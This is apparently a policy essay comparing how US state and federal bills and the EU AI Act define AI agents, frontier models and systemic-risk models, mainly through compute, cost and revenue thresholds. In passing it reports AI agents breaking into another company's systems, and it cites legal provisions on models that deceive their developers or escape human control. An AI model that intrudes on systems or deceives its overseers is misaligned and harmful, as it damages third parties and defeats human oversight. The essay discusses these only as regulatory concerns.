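A thermostat is outside Feng and colleagues' scale because they reserve the term "AI agent" for software that contains at least one AI model. Without that condition, it would be close to L5, since nobody has to approve each time it turns on the heating. Low human involvement is therefore a poor guide to risk unless regulators also consider what the system can affect.

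The two chatbots differ only in that one has a search tool. Under IMDA's framework, it is unclear whether a single search makes a chatbot an agent. The search does not change the chatbot's level on Feng's scale, because the user still asks each question and decides what to do with the answer. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at L1 but "deep research", in which a chatbot conducts a long series of searches, at L3 to L5. A developer can therefore move the product well past the borderline by letting it keep searching.

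The e-mail workflow produces the sharpest disagreement. It runs all night without a person, which makes the user an observer, as in L5, the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale. But its developer fixed every step in advance and the model only picks a label, so it lacks the independent planning that IMDA expects and that Feng and colleagues also attribute to L5 agents. How much the workflow matters in practice depends on the folders, since a wrong label may delay an invoice by a day or send a customer's medical complaint to a folder that nobody reads.

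The same ambiguity helps explain a conflict between surveys. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place some deployed business agents at L5. Full autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale means doing all tasks without oversight, which no current product does, but an agent can reach L5 on Feng's scale by doing one narrow job without human involvement.

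### One model at several levels

Claude Code's place in the table depends on settings that its user can change, so Staufer and colleagues grade it from L1 to L4. In planning mode, it behaves much like a simple chatbot. With automatic approval on, it can take many steps with different tools before it asks for anything.

The agent working on the shop's payment page could move from L1 to L5 without any change to the model's weights. It is at L1 if it can only read files and suggest changes, while the programmer decides what to do. It is at L4 if it can edit files and run tests but needs the programmer's approval before any change goes live. It is at L5 if it publishes its changes overnight and the programmer can only read the log or shut it down.

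Permissions can also increase the risk without changing the level. At L4, the agent might work on a copy of the shop's database or on the live one with customers' card details. The programmer approves the same steps in both cases, but an error in the live database could charge thousands of people twice. Feng's scale puts both cases at L4, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade is meant to reflect the difference. A rule for agents would need to cover both how often the agent asks for approval and what it can access.

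A grade therefore applies to a deployment, meaning a model with particular tools, permissions and environment, just as an SAE level applies to the feature in use. The company that trained the model cannot know the grade in advance. Feng and colleagues accept this, and under their proposal a certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or environment changed, although minor updates could get a faster review. That might work for a bank that changes its software twice a year, but no certifying body could keep up with coding agents, because a programmer can give one a new tool in seconds.

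A regulator could instead certify the highest level that a product's settings allow and hold whoever raises the permissions responsible for the change. On business platforms, that person often works for the customer. Staufer and colleagues grade HubSpot's Breeze agents at L1 to L3 while a customer is setting them up, and at L5 once changes in the customer's data trigger them automatically. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but the customer can turn this off.

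## The frontier model in American law

An agent's risks depend on tools and permissions that a customer may choose long after the developer has trained the model. Laws on frontier models apply to the company that trains the model, sometimes before training has finished, so they need a test that the company can apply early and on its own. American drafters have nearly always chosen training compute as that test and then argued about what to add to it.

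### From a researchers' term to an executive order

The word "frontier" spread through AI policy in the summer of 2023. In July, Markus Anderljung and a large group of co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies proposed rules for "frontier AI", which they defined as highly capable foundation models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for models more capable than any that then existed.

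Drafters have rarely said whether a model counts as "frontier" because it is dangerous or because it leads the field. The distinction matters because a dangerous model remains dangerous after competitors catch up and it no longer leads.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the term "dual-use foundation models" and defined it twice. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets the two definitions side by side. The first describes a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model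 also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to do these things, even if it has safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

This definition is close to what worried the government, but a company could hardly apply it in time, because the order required reports from companies that were still developing such models or showed an intent to. The order therefore told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duty and keep them up to date. Until it did, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as genes.

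A model could meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose one company trained a harmless model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and another used 5 × 10^25 to train a model that was very good at breaking into computers. Reporting depended on the compute threshold that stood in for the description, so the first company would have had to report and the second would not, even though only the second company's model fit the description.

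### Why 10^26

*Legal Considerations* reports that the most capable models of the time had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A model above 10^26 would have needed at least twice as many, and the paper gives this step beyond known models as at least part of the reason for the number. The threshold was therefore meant to give the government notice of the next generation of models, not to estimate the point at which models become dangerous.

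A law could also have addressed unfamiliarity directly, if that was the concern. The Toxic Substances Control Act restricts the manufacture of "new" chemicals, meaning those missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps. A similar rule for AI would cover models that regulators did not yet understand and stop covering them as knowledge improved. *Legal Considerations* acknowledges the appeal of a category that would move with the technology, but points out that somebody would still have to decide which models were unfamiliar. That would probably require either a proxy or a regulator with the power to sort models case by case. Models would also be harder to list than chemicals, because two versions of a model may share a name and behave differently, while a chemical has a fixed formula that an official can look up.

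The Department of Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. By then, state bills were using the same threshold.

### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have placed safety duties on the developers of "covered models". In the version that the state Senate passed in May, a model was covered if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. It was also covered if it was trained with enough computing power that people could reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a model trained above that threshold in 2024, judged by commonly used benchmarks.

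The bill included the second condition because algorithms improve. If developers learned to get the same performance from a fifth of the computation, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could match the 2024 standard, and the bill would cover it.

Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, according to a 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Repeated amendments in the Assembly removed the performance condition. The final text required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. The developer would calculate that cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training.

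An "or" adds a second way into a category, so it can only make the category larger. An "and" adds a second hurdle, so it can only make it smaller. Four invented models show the effect:

| Model | Operations | Cost of training | As good as a 2024 model above 10^26? | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and expensive | 2 × 10^26 | $150 million | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
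| Large but cheap | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| Small and weak | 2 × 10^25 | $30 million | No | Not covered | Not covered |

The cost condition excluded nothing at first, because in 2024 a developer could not buy 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. But computing gets cheaper. Under the final text, the compute a model needed in order to be covered was the larger of two amounts:

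10^26 operations, or $100 million ÷ (price of one operation)

At one dollar per 10^18 operations, reaching the original threshold of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. At ten cents, $100 million buys 10^27 operations, so a developer could use nine times the original threshold and remain outside the law. The dollar figure would also have risen each year with inflation, according to AGORA's copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

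Each version suits one of the two meanings of "frontier". The May text would have covered any later model as capable as the best models of 2024, even if it was years behind the leaders and cost little to train. That makes sense if the 2024 level was dangerous. If it was not, the clause would eventually have covered a great many ordinary models. The final text limited the category to companies that spend heavily, which fits the idea of leading the field, but it would have let a dangerous ability leave the category once it became cheap. A rule about danger should not relax at that point, because more people can then obtain the ability.

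The final version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also covered fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning, subject to a separate board's approval. The agency could not have changed the minimum cost or replaced compute with another measure.

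Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, more specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. A different threshold would not have resolved this objection, because he was criticising the use of size and cost as a proxy for danger.

### SB 53, the law in force in California

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which reported in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. The law mostly requires companies to publish information and report incidents.

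California's SB 53 sets its scope through a series of linked definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The law defines an artificial intelligence model in wording very close to the OECD's definition of an AI system. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

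None of these steps mentions danger. The executive order listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in its definition of a model. SB 53 puts them in its definition of "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company uses the compute figure to find out whether the law applies to it. If it is also large, it must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, including which capabilities it would treat as a warning. This avoids the order's awkward pair of definitions, but it lets each large developer write its own definition of a dangerous capability.

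The chain also leaves out some models that the executive order covered. A model trained only on gene sequences, using 2 × 10^24 operations, was far above the order's biological threshold. Under SB 53 it is probably not a foundation model, however much compute is used to train it, because its developer did not design it for general output.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
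|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

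In mid-2025 an Assembly committee added a test of $100 million in annual revenue to the existing compute test to spare smaller startups, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer then had to pass both tests to be a "large developer". By September legislators had raised the figure to $500 million, according to a later analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Under the law as enacted, a frontier developer that falls below the revenue threshold has fewer duties but still has some, so requiring both tests weakens the law less than it would have weakened SB 1047.

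Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance staff but a poor one for risk, since a laboratory can raise billions from investors without having any revenue. The legislature partly anticipated such criticism, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, but the law he signed has the same compute threshold.

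### Which computation counts

SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. In reinforcement learning, a developer improves a model by rewarding good answers or completed tasks, which can take a lot of computation. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. Without this clause, the company could have stayed below the threshold by shifting computation from the original training run to reinforcement learning.

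Adding up the computing power is harder when two companies share the work. If one company publishes the weights of a model it trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25, the total exceeds 10^26 and the second company appears to have a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and on the most natural reading neither company has. There would then be a frontier model but no frontier developer, so nobody would owe the duties. SB 1047 would have missed this case too, because its fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models and the starting model would not have been one.

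The law does not mention the computing operations a company uses for abandoned trial runs or to generate training text for one model with another. It also does not define when a modified model is different enough to need a new transparency report. A large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides this.

A company that plans to use more compute than the threshold becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, because the definition covers intended as well as actual compute. A company that starts with a smaller run and keeps training the same model becomes one only when it decides to exceed the threshold or its total compute does so.

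### Who may change the number

In July 2025, SB 53 would still have let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Legislators removed that power before they passed the bill. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year thereafter, and recommend any changes to the legislature, which would have to pass a new statute to adopt them.

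The department must consider whether a developer could know before training that the law would apply, how simple the test is, whether an outsider could check the result, and what thresholds federal law and international standards use. These criteria mostly favour compute over tests of capability, but compute meets the third less well, because if a company doesn't publish its total, outsiders can only estimate it.

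SB 1047 would have let an agency change the numerical threshold but no other part of the definition. Under SB 53, an agency can question any part of the definition in a yearly report, but only the legislature can change it. That process is slow for a technology that changes month by month. But the threshold determines which companies the state regulates, and there is a good case for leaving that decision to elected politicians, particularly when they have said they want to avoid burdening smaller companies.

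### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. In that version, a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, as in the final SB 1047. A smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs, a process called distillation, also counted if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. The act's duties applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

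Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments followed in March 2026. They replaced the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. A laboratory that had spent $300 million on computing but had little revenue would have had duties under the original act, but does not count as a large developer under the new test. The change gave companies a more uniform rule across the two states but removed a measure that depended on what a developer was building.

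Illinois has since enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, groups the three states' laws together as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out California's SB 53, credits that law with inspiring the other two. It also lists which companies to cover among the choices California still has to make, a year after the law passed.

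### The federal proposals of 2026

In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Under the bill, licensed outside evaluators would examine AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but leave other state laws, such as those on child safety, in place.

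Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which *Politico* published on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The draft would also override the three state laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the language on state law "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

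That imprecision matters more than it would in an ordinary safety law, where an overly broad definition burdens companies that pose little risk. When a federal law also removes state rules on the same subject, a broader definition removes more of them. A company might then welcome a broad federal category if the federal duties were light enough.

Hashim's other main complaint is that the rules would be too rigid. The Department of Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a law overriding state rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

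Congress could write that flexibility into a statute by telling an agency to define the frontier model and keep the definition current. *Legal Considerations* describes two ways this might fail. If Congress authorised the agency only to adjust a compute figure, the agency could not switch to another measure when compute stopped being useful. If Congress gave the agency very broad discretion, opponents could argue that legislators had given away their own power. That argument seldom succeeds at present. Courts require only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. But some commentators expect the Court to become stricter, and it might require more guidance from Congress for a definition as important as one that decides who may train the most powerful AI models.

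Neither proposal has become law. Obernolte and Trahan also released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it under that name. Bills that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

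### California's bills of December 2026

According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, newly sworn-in California legislators introduced several AI safety bills on 7 December 2026 and will consider them in the session that begins in earnest on 4 January. Two of the bills would change who counts as being at the frontier.

AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, partly in response to that law's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold for a report. Under the present text, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures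 someone. An intrusion that hurt nobody and did less than catastrophic damage could qualify only under a clause about models that deceive their own developer, which requires evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

AB 1 would widen the reporting duty and have the state place evaluators inside large frontier developers. It would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB*. It would define a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue.

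SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow AI development. Its strictest rules would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay.

The different tests of size select quite different companies. Suppose that each of the following has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations:

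| Company | SB 53: revenue above $500 million | RAISE as first passed: over $100 million on computing for frontier models | AB 1: over $100 million a year on frontier research | SB 27: over $1 billion a year on frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with no product that spends $2 billion a year on research, mostly on computing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A retail chain with $50 billion in revenue that spent $80 million on its only model | Yes | No | No | No |
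| An AI company with $300 million in revenue that spends $400 million a year on research, over half of it on computing for frontier models | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Research spending is a much better guide than revenue to which companies push the technology forward. But it is harder for an outsider to check, and a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and computers count as frontier research.

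With the compute threshold at 10^25, these spending tests would largely determine which companies the bill covers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which falls short of SB 53's threshold, would be a frontier model under SB 27 despite being far behind the best models of late 2026. SB 27's technical definition of "frontier model" is therefore fairly broad, and the bill uses the $1 billion test to identify the companies that are actually at the frontier.

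### The exemption that worries SB 27's supporters

From 1 April 2027, SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that very large frontier developers could use for frontier research. It would also bar them from using a newly finished frontier model to help build the next one until a set period had passed. During that period they could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The bill currently leaves both the cap and the length of the period blank.

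Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, strongly support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. Their first concern is that models trained with 10^25 operations or fewer are exempt. If the delay is six months and a company finishes a very large model in June, it may not use that model for frontier research until December, but it may train a new model with 9 × 10^24 operations and use it at once. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for such a model to beat the older, larger models the company could still use during the delay. The company would then lose little by waiting. If work with small models were also exempt from the limit on computing power, the bill would be even weaker.

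The same threshold also affects which developers are covered. According to Lifland and colleagues, the $1 billion counts only spending on research on models above 10^25. A developer could therefore move research to smaller models until its counted spending fell below the line, and neither limit would apply to it. It could also leave the research to startups that use its newest models without delay, and later benefit from the startups' findings.

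The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations, so a company with several kinds of chip could assign them in whichever way made its research share look smallest. Independent verification of the companies' reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the limits took effect.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would be simple, but the delay might then apply to every small model a very large developer used in its research, including many that posed no risk. A revision could keep the threshold and also cover models that perform as well as those above it. California's Senate passed a similar provision in May 2024, but the Assembly took it out. Companies and the state would again have to agree on which benchmarks show that two models are equally good.

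## The European Union's test for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act treats training compute above 10^25 operations as evidence of what a model can do. The developer may argue that this evidence is misleading in its case, and the European Commission may classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. California's SB 53 uses a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and covers a company that crosses it even if the company shows that its model performs poorly.

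The Act has two categories of general-purpose AI model, one inside the other. Providers of any general-purpose model have duties on documentation, copyright and training data, with a partial exemption for open-source models. Providers of models that count as having "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026. Since then the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

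### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into other companies' products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

A small developer might not know from those phrases whether its model qualified. The European Commission decided that it could not list every relevant task, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test. A model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

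The threshold of 10^23 operations is based on a recital that describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that training typically took about 10^23 operations. The threshold matches the recital's parameter count only loosely. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its training took only 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Another has 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text as the first.

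The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the final figure tenfold because it dropped several smaller models from its examples. Universities and non-profits had trained these models purely for research, and the Commission did not consider them typical of what the Act should cover.

Since the test is only indicative, the wording of Article 3(63) prevails when the two disagree. The guidelines work through several cases:

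| Model | Training compute | Meets the indicative test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Model that only writes songs with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Model that only plays chess | 10^24 | No | No |
| Language model that handles few tasks | 10^22 | No | No |

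The transcription and songwriting models both produce language but can do little else. A model below 10^23 could still qualify if it were unusually versatile. Developers of ordinary chatbot models can get a quick answer from the test, but developers of unusual models still have to argue about what "significant generality" means.

### "The most advanced models"

A general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread widely.

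American drafters rarely said whether a frontier model was one that led the field or one that was dangerous. The AI Act treats the two as going together. Article 3(64) identifies the leading models, and Article 3(65) attributes the danger to them. This link weakens as the field advances, because the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to move as models improve. A model that could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers might therefore stop matching the leaders while remaining just as dangerous.

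Article 51 calls for evaluating capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The guidelines leave the choice of tools to later legislation, so for now classification depends mainly on compute. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds unless the affected party shows that it is wrong in that case.

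### Counting the operations

The Commission's guidelines generally require a provider to count any computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. They address computation used to generate training text and computation used in failed experiments, neither of which SB 53 mentions.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests of the model, including attempts to break its safeguards |
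| Generating private training text with a model, including samples the developer throws away | Generating training text that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a larger model from which the developer distilled this one |
| Any other step that directly updates the parameters | Experiments that help only through what people learn from them |

If a company uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private text for it to learn from, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. All the computation used to generate the text counts, even if the company keeps only the best tenth, because it had to generate all of the text to find that tenth. But for the lower threshold of 10^23, only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts.

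A provider can estimate the total from the numbers of parameters and tokens, with the factor of six from Kaplan and colleagues, or from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the operations each could perform per second at full speed, and U the share of that speed they reach. For one common chip, the guidelines use 989 trillion for H and 50% for U. At those values, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

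The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 might have used 1.04 × 10^25, enough to trigger the presumption. Such cases should be rare, but officials also have few ways to catch a dishonest estimate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 open letter in which civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute.

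### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. Lawmakers reasoned that companies reserve computing power long in advance, so they can know early whether they will meet the threshold. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must state its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the figure.

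A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations must keep counting the compute it uses to train the model further. The Commission treats all later training by the same provider, including training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model released at 9 × 10^24 could therefore exceed the threshold through an update.

With its notification, the provider may submit arguments that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. It can use benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished, to argue that the model does not match the most advanced models. The guidelines also strongly advise the provider to describe the model's architecture, data and expected use of tools. The provider bears the burden of proof and needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption".

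A provider could also concede that its model is among the leaders but argue that it is safe. That argument looks very hard to win. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because in its view a model with safeguards still has risks that the provider must keep assessing. The guidelines give no example of a leading model for which the argument would succeed.

Suppose a company finished a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at the end of 2026, using 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and it scored far below the leading models on every major benchmark. The company would have a good case under Article 3(64). But the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold, so using nearly four times that amount would count against the company. This is a little circular, because the company would be disputing that compute shows what its model can do.

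Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and let it respond. The guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision, and the provider must meet all the duties while it waits. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider is told. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission may still return the model to the category later.

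As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a provider that has successfully rebutted the presumption.

### Designation below the threshold

Crossing 10^25 triggers the presumption, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can also designate models below that threshold if they may pose systemic risks. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. After an alert, the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

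The Commission must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the list, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation. As adopted in 2024, the annex also covers a model's types of input and output, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

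The criteria on use could bring in a model that would not qualify on compute. If a company trained a fairly modest model with 5 × 10^24 operations and 20,000 European firms came to rely on it for their accounts, a fault in it could do widespread damage. The Commission could argue for designating the model because of its reach, even if many more capable models had far fewer users.

Read literally, Article 51 puts any model with high-impact capabilities in the category, whatever its compute, so the duties would seem to apply at once to an efficient model that matches the leading ones. But under the guidelines, only compute-based tests currently trigger notification. The provider of a leading model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations might therefore owe all the duties without having to tell anyone. A designation would remove the doubt, and for models designated on the Annex XIII criteria, the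 duties start when the provider learns of the decision.

The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider failed to report it. In that case the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the provider may have to pay a fine. If the Commission designated a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons".

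The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The public record so far appears to contain no designation of a model below 10^25.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

Companies often adapt a model that somebody else trained. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself, and the Commission did not want every small adjustment to make it one. Under the guidelines, the company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

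Take a model with systemic risk that has 500 billion parameters and whose developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 3 × 10^25 operations, and a third of this is 10^25. Three other companies then train it further, adjusting all its parameters:

| Modification | Tokens | Compute | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legal publisher adds court judgments | 10 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 0.1% | No |
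| A company adds text in several languages | 3 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | 30% | No |
| A company adds more text in the same languages | 4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

The last company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It has to notify the Commission and assess the risks, because the Commission thinks the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of so large a change. If the original had been an ordinary general-purpose model, and the modified model's training compute had stayed below 10^25 floating-point operations, the company would only have had to document its changes and the data it added, and apply a copyright policy to that data.

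The rule uses a share because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training a model on a billion words takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters, though the model may change no more.

Some companies will not know or be able to estimate how much compute the original model took. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then set the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The company in the second row would exceed that and become a provider. This substitute is stricter than the normal rule for any original above 10^25, so a company planning a large modification has good reason to ask the developer how much compute the original took.

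Few modifications are close to these limits. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission's AI Office assumed when it drafted the rule that no existing modification would make a company the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission expects the number of affected companies to grow as modifiers use more compute.

The rule can leave a gap much like the one in SB 53. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The first company never reached the threshold itself, and the second would not normally be a provider because it used only 22% of the original compute, less than one-third. But the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as the provider if the modification changed the model significantly.

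### Changing the number

Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend the EU's threshold when this is necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission would do so through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers in an existing law. The Parliament or the Council can block such an act, but they don't have to pass a new statute. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature.

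Lawmakers named two developments that might justify changing the threshold, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but these can support opposite changes. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If hardware becomes cheaper, the leading developers will use more compute, which is a reason to raise the threshold so that it still picks out the leaders. The Commission's moving standard of "most advanced" favours raising it, while a concern with fixed dangers, such as a given level of skill at cyberattacks, favours lowering it.

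Most of the pressure on the compute threshold has been to raise it. In 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to tell member states its intentions at a meeting that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but put work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items that might be postponed.

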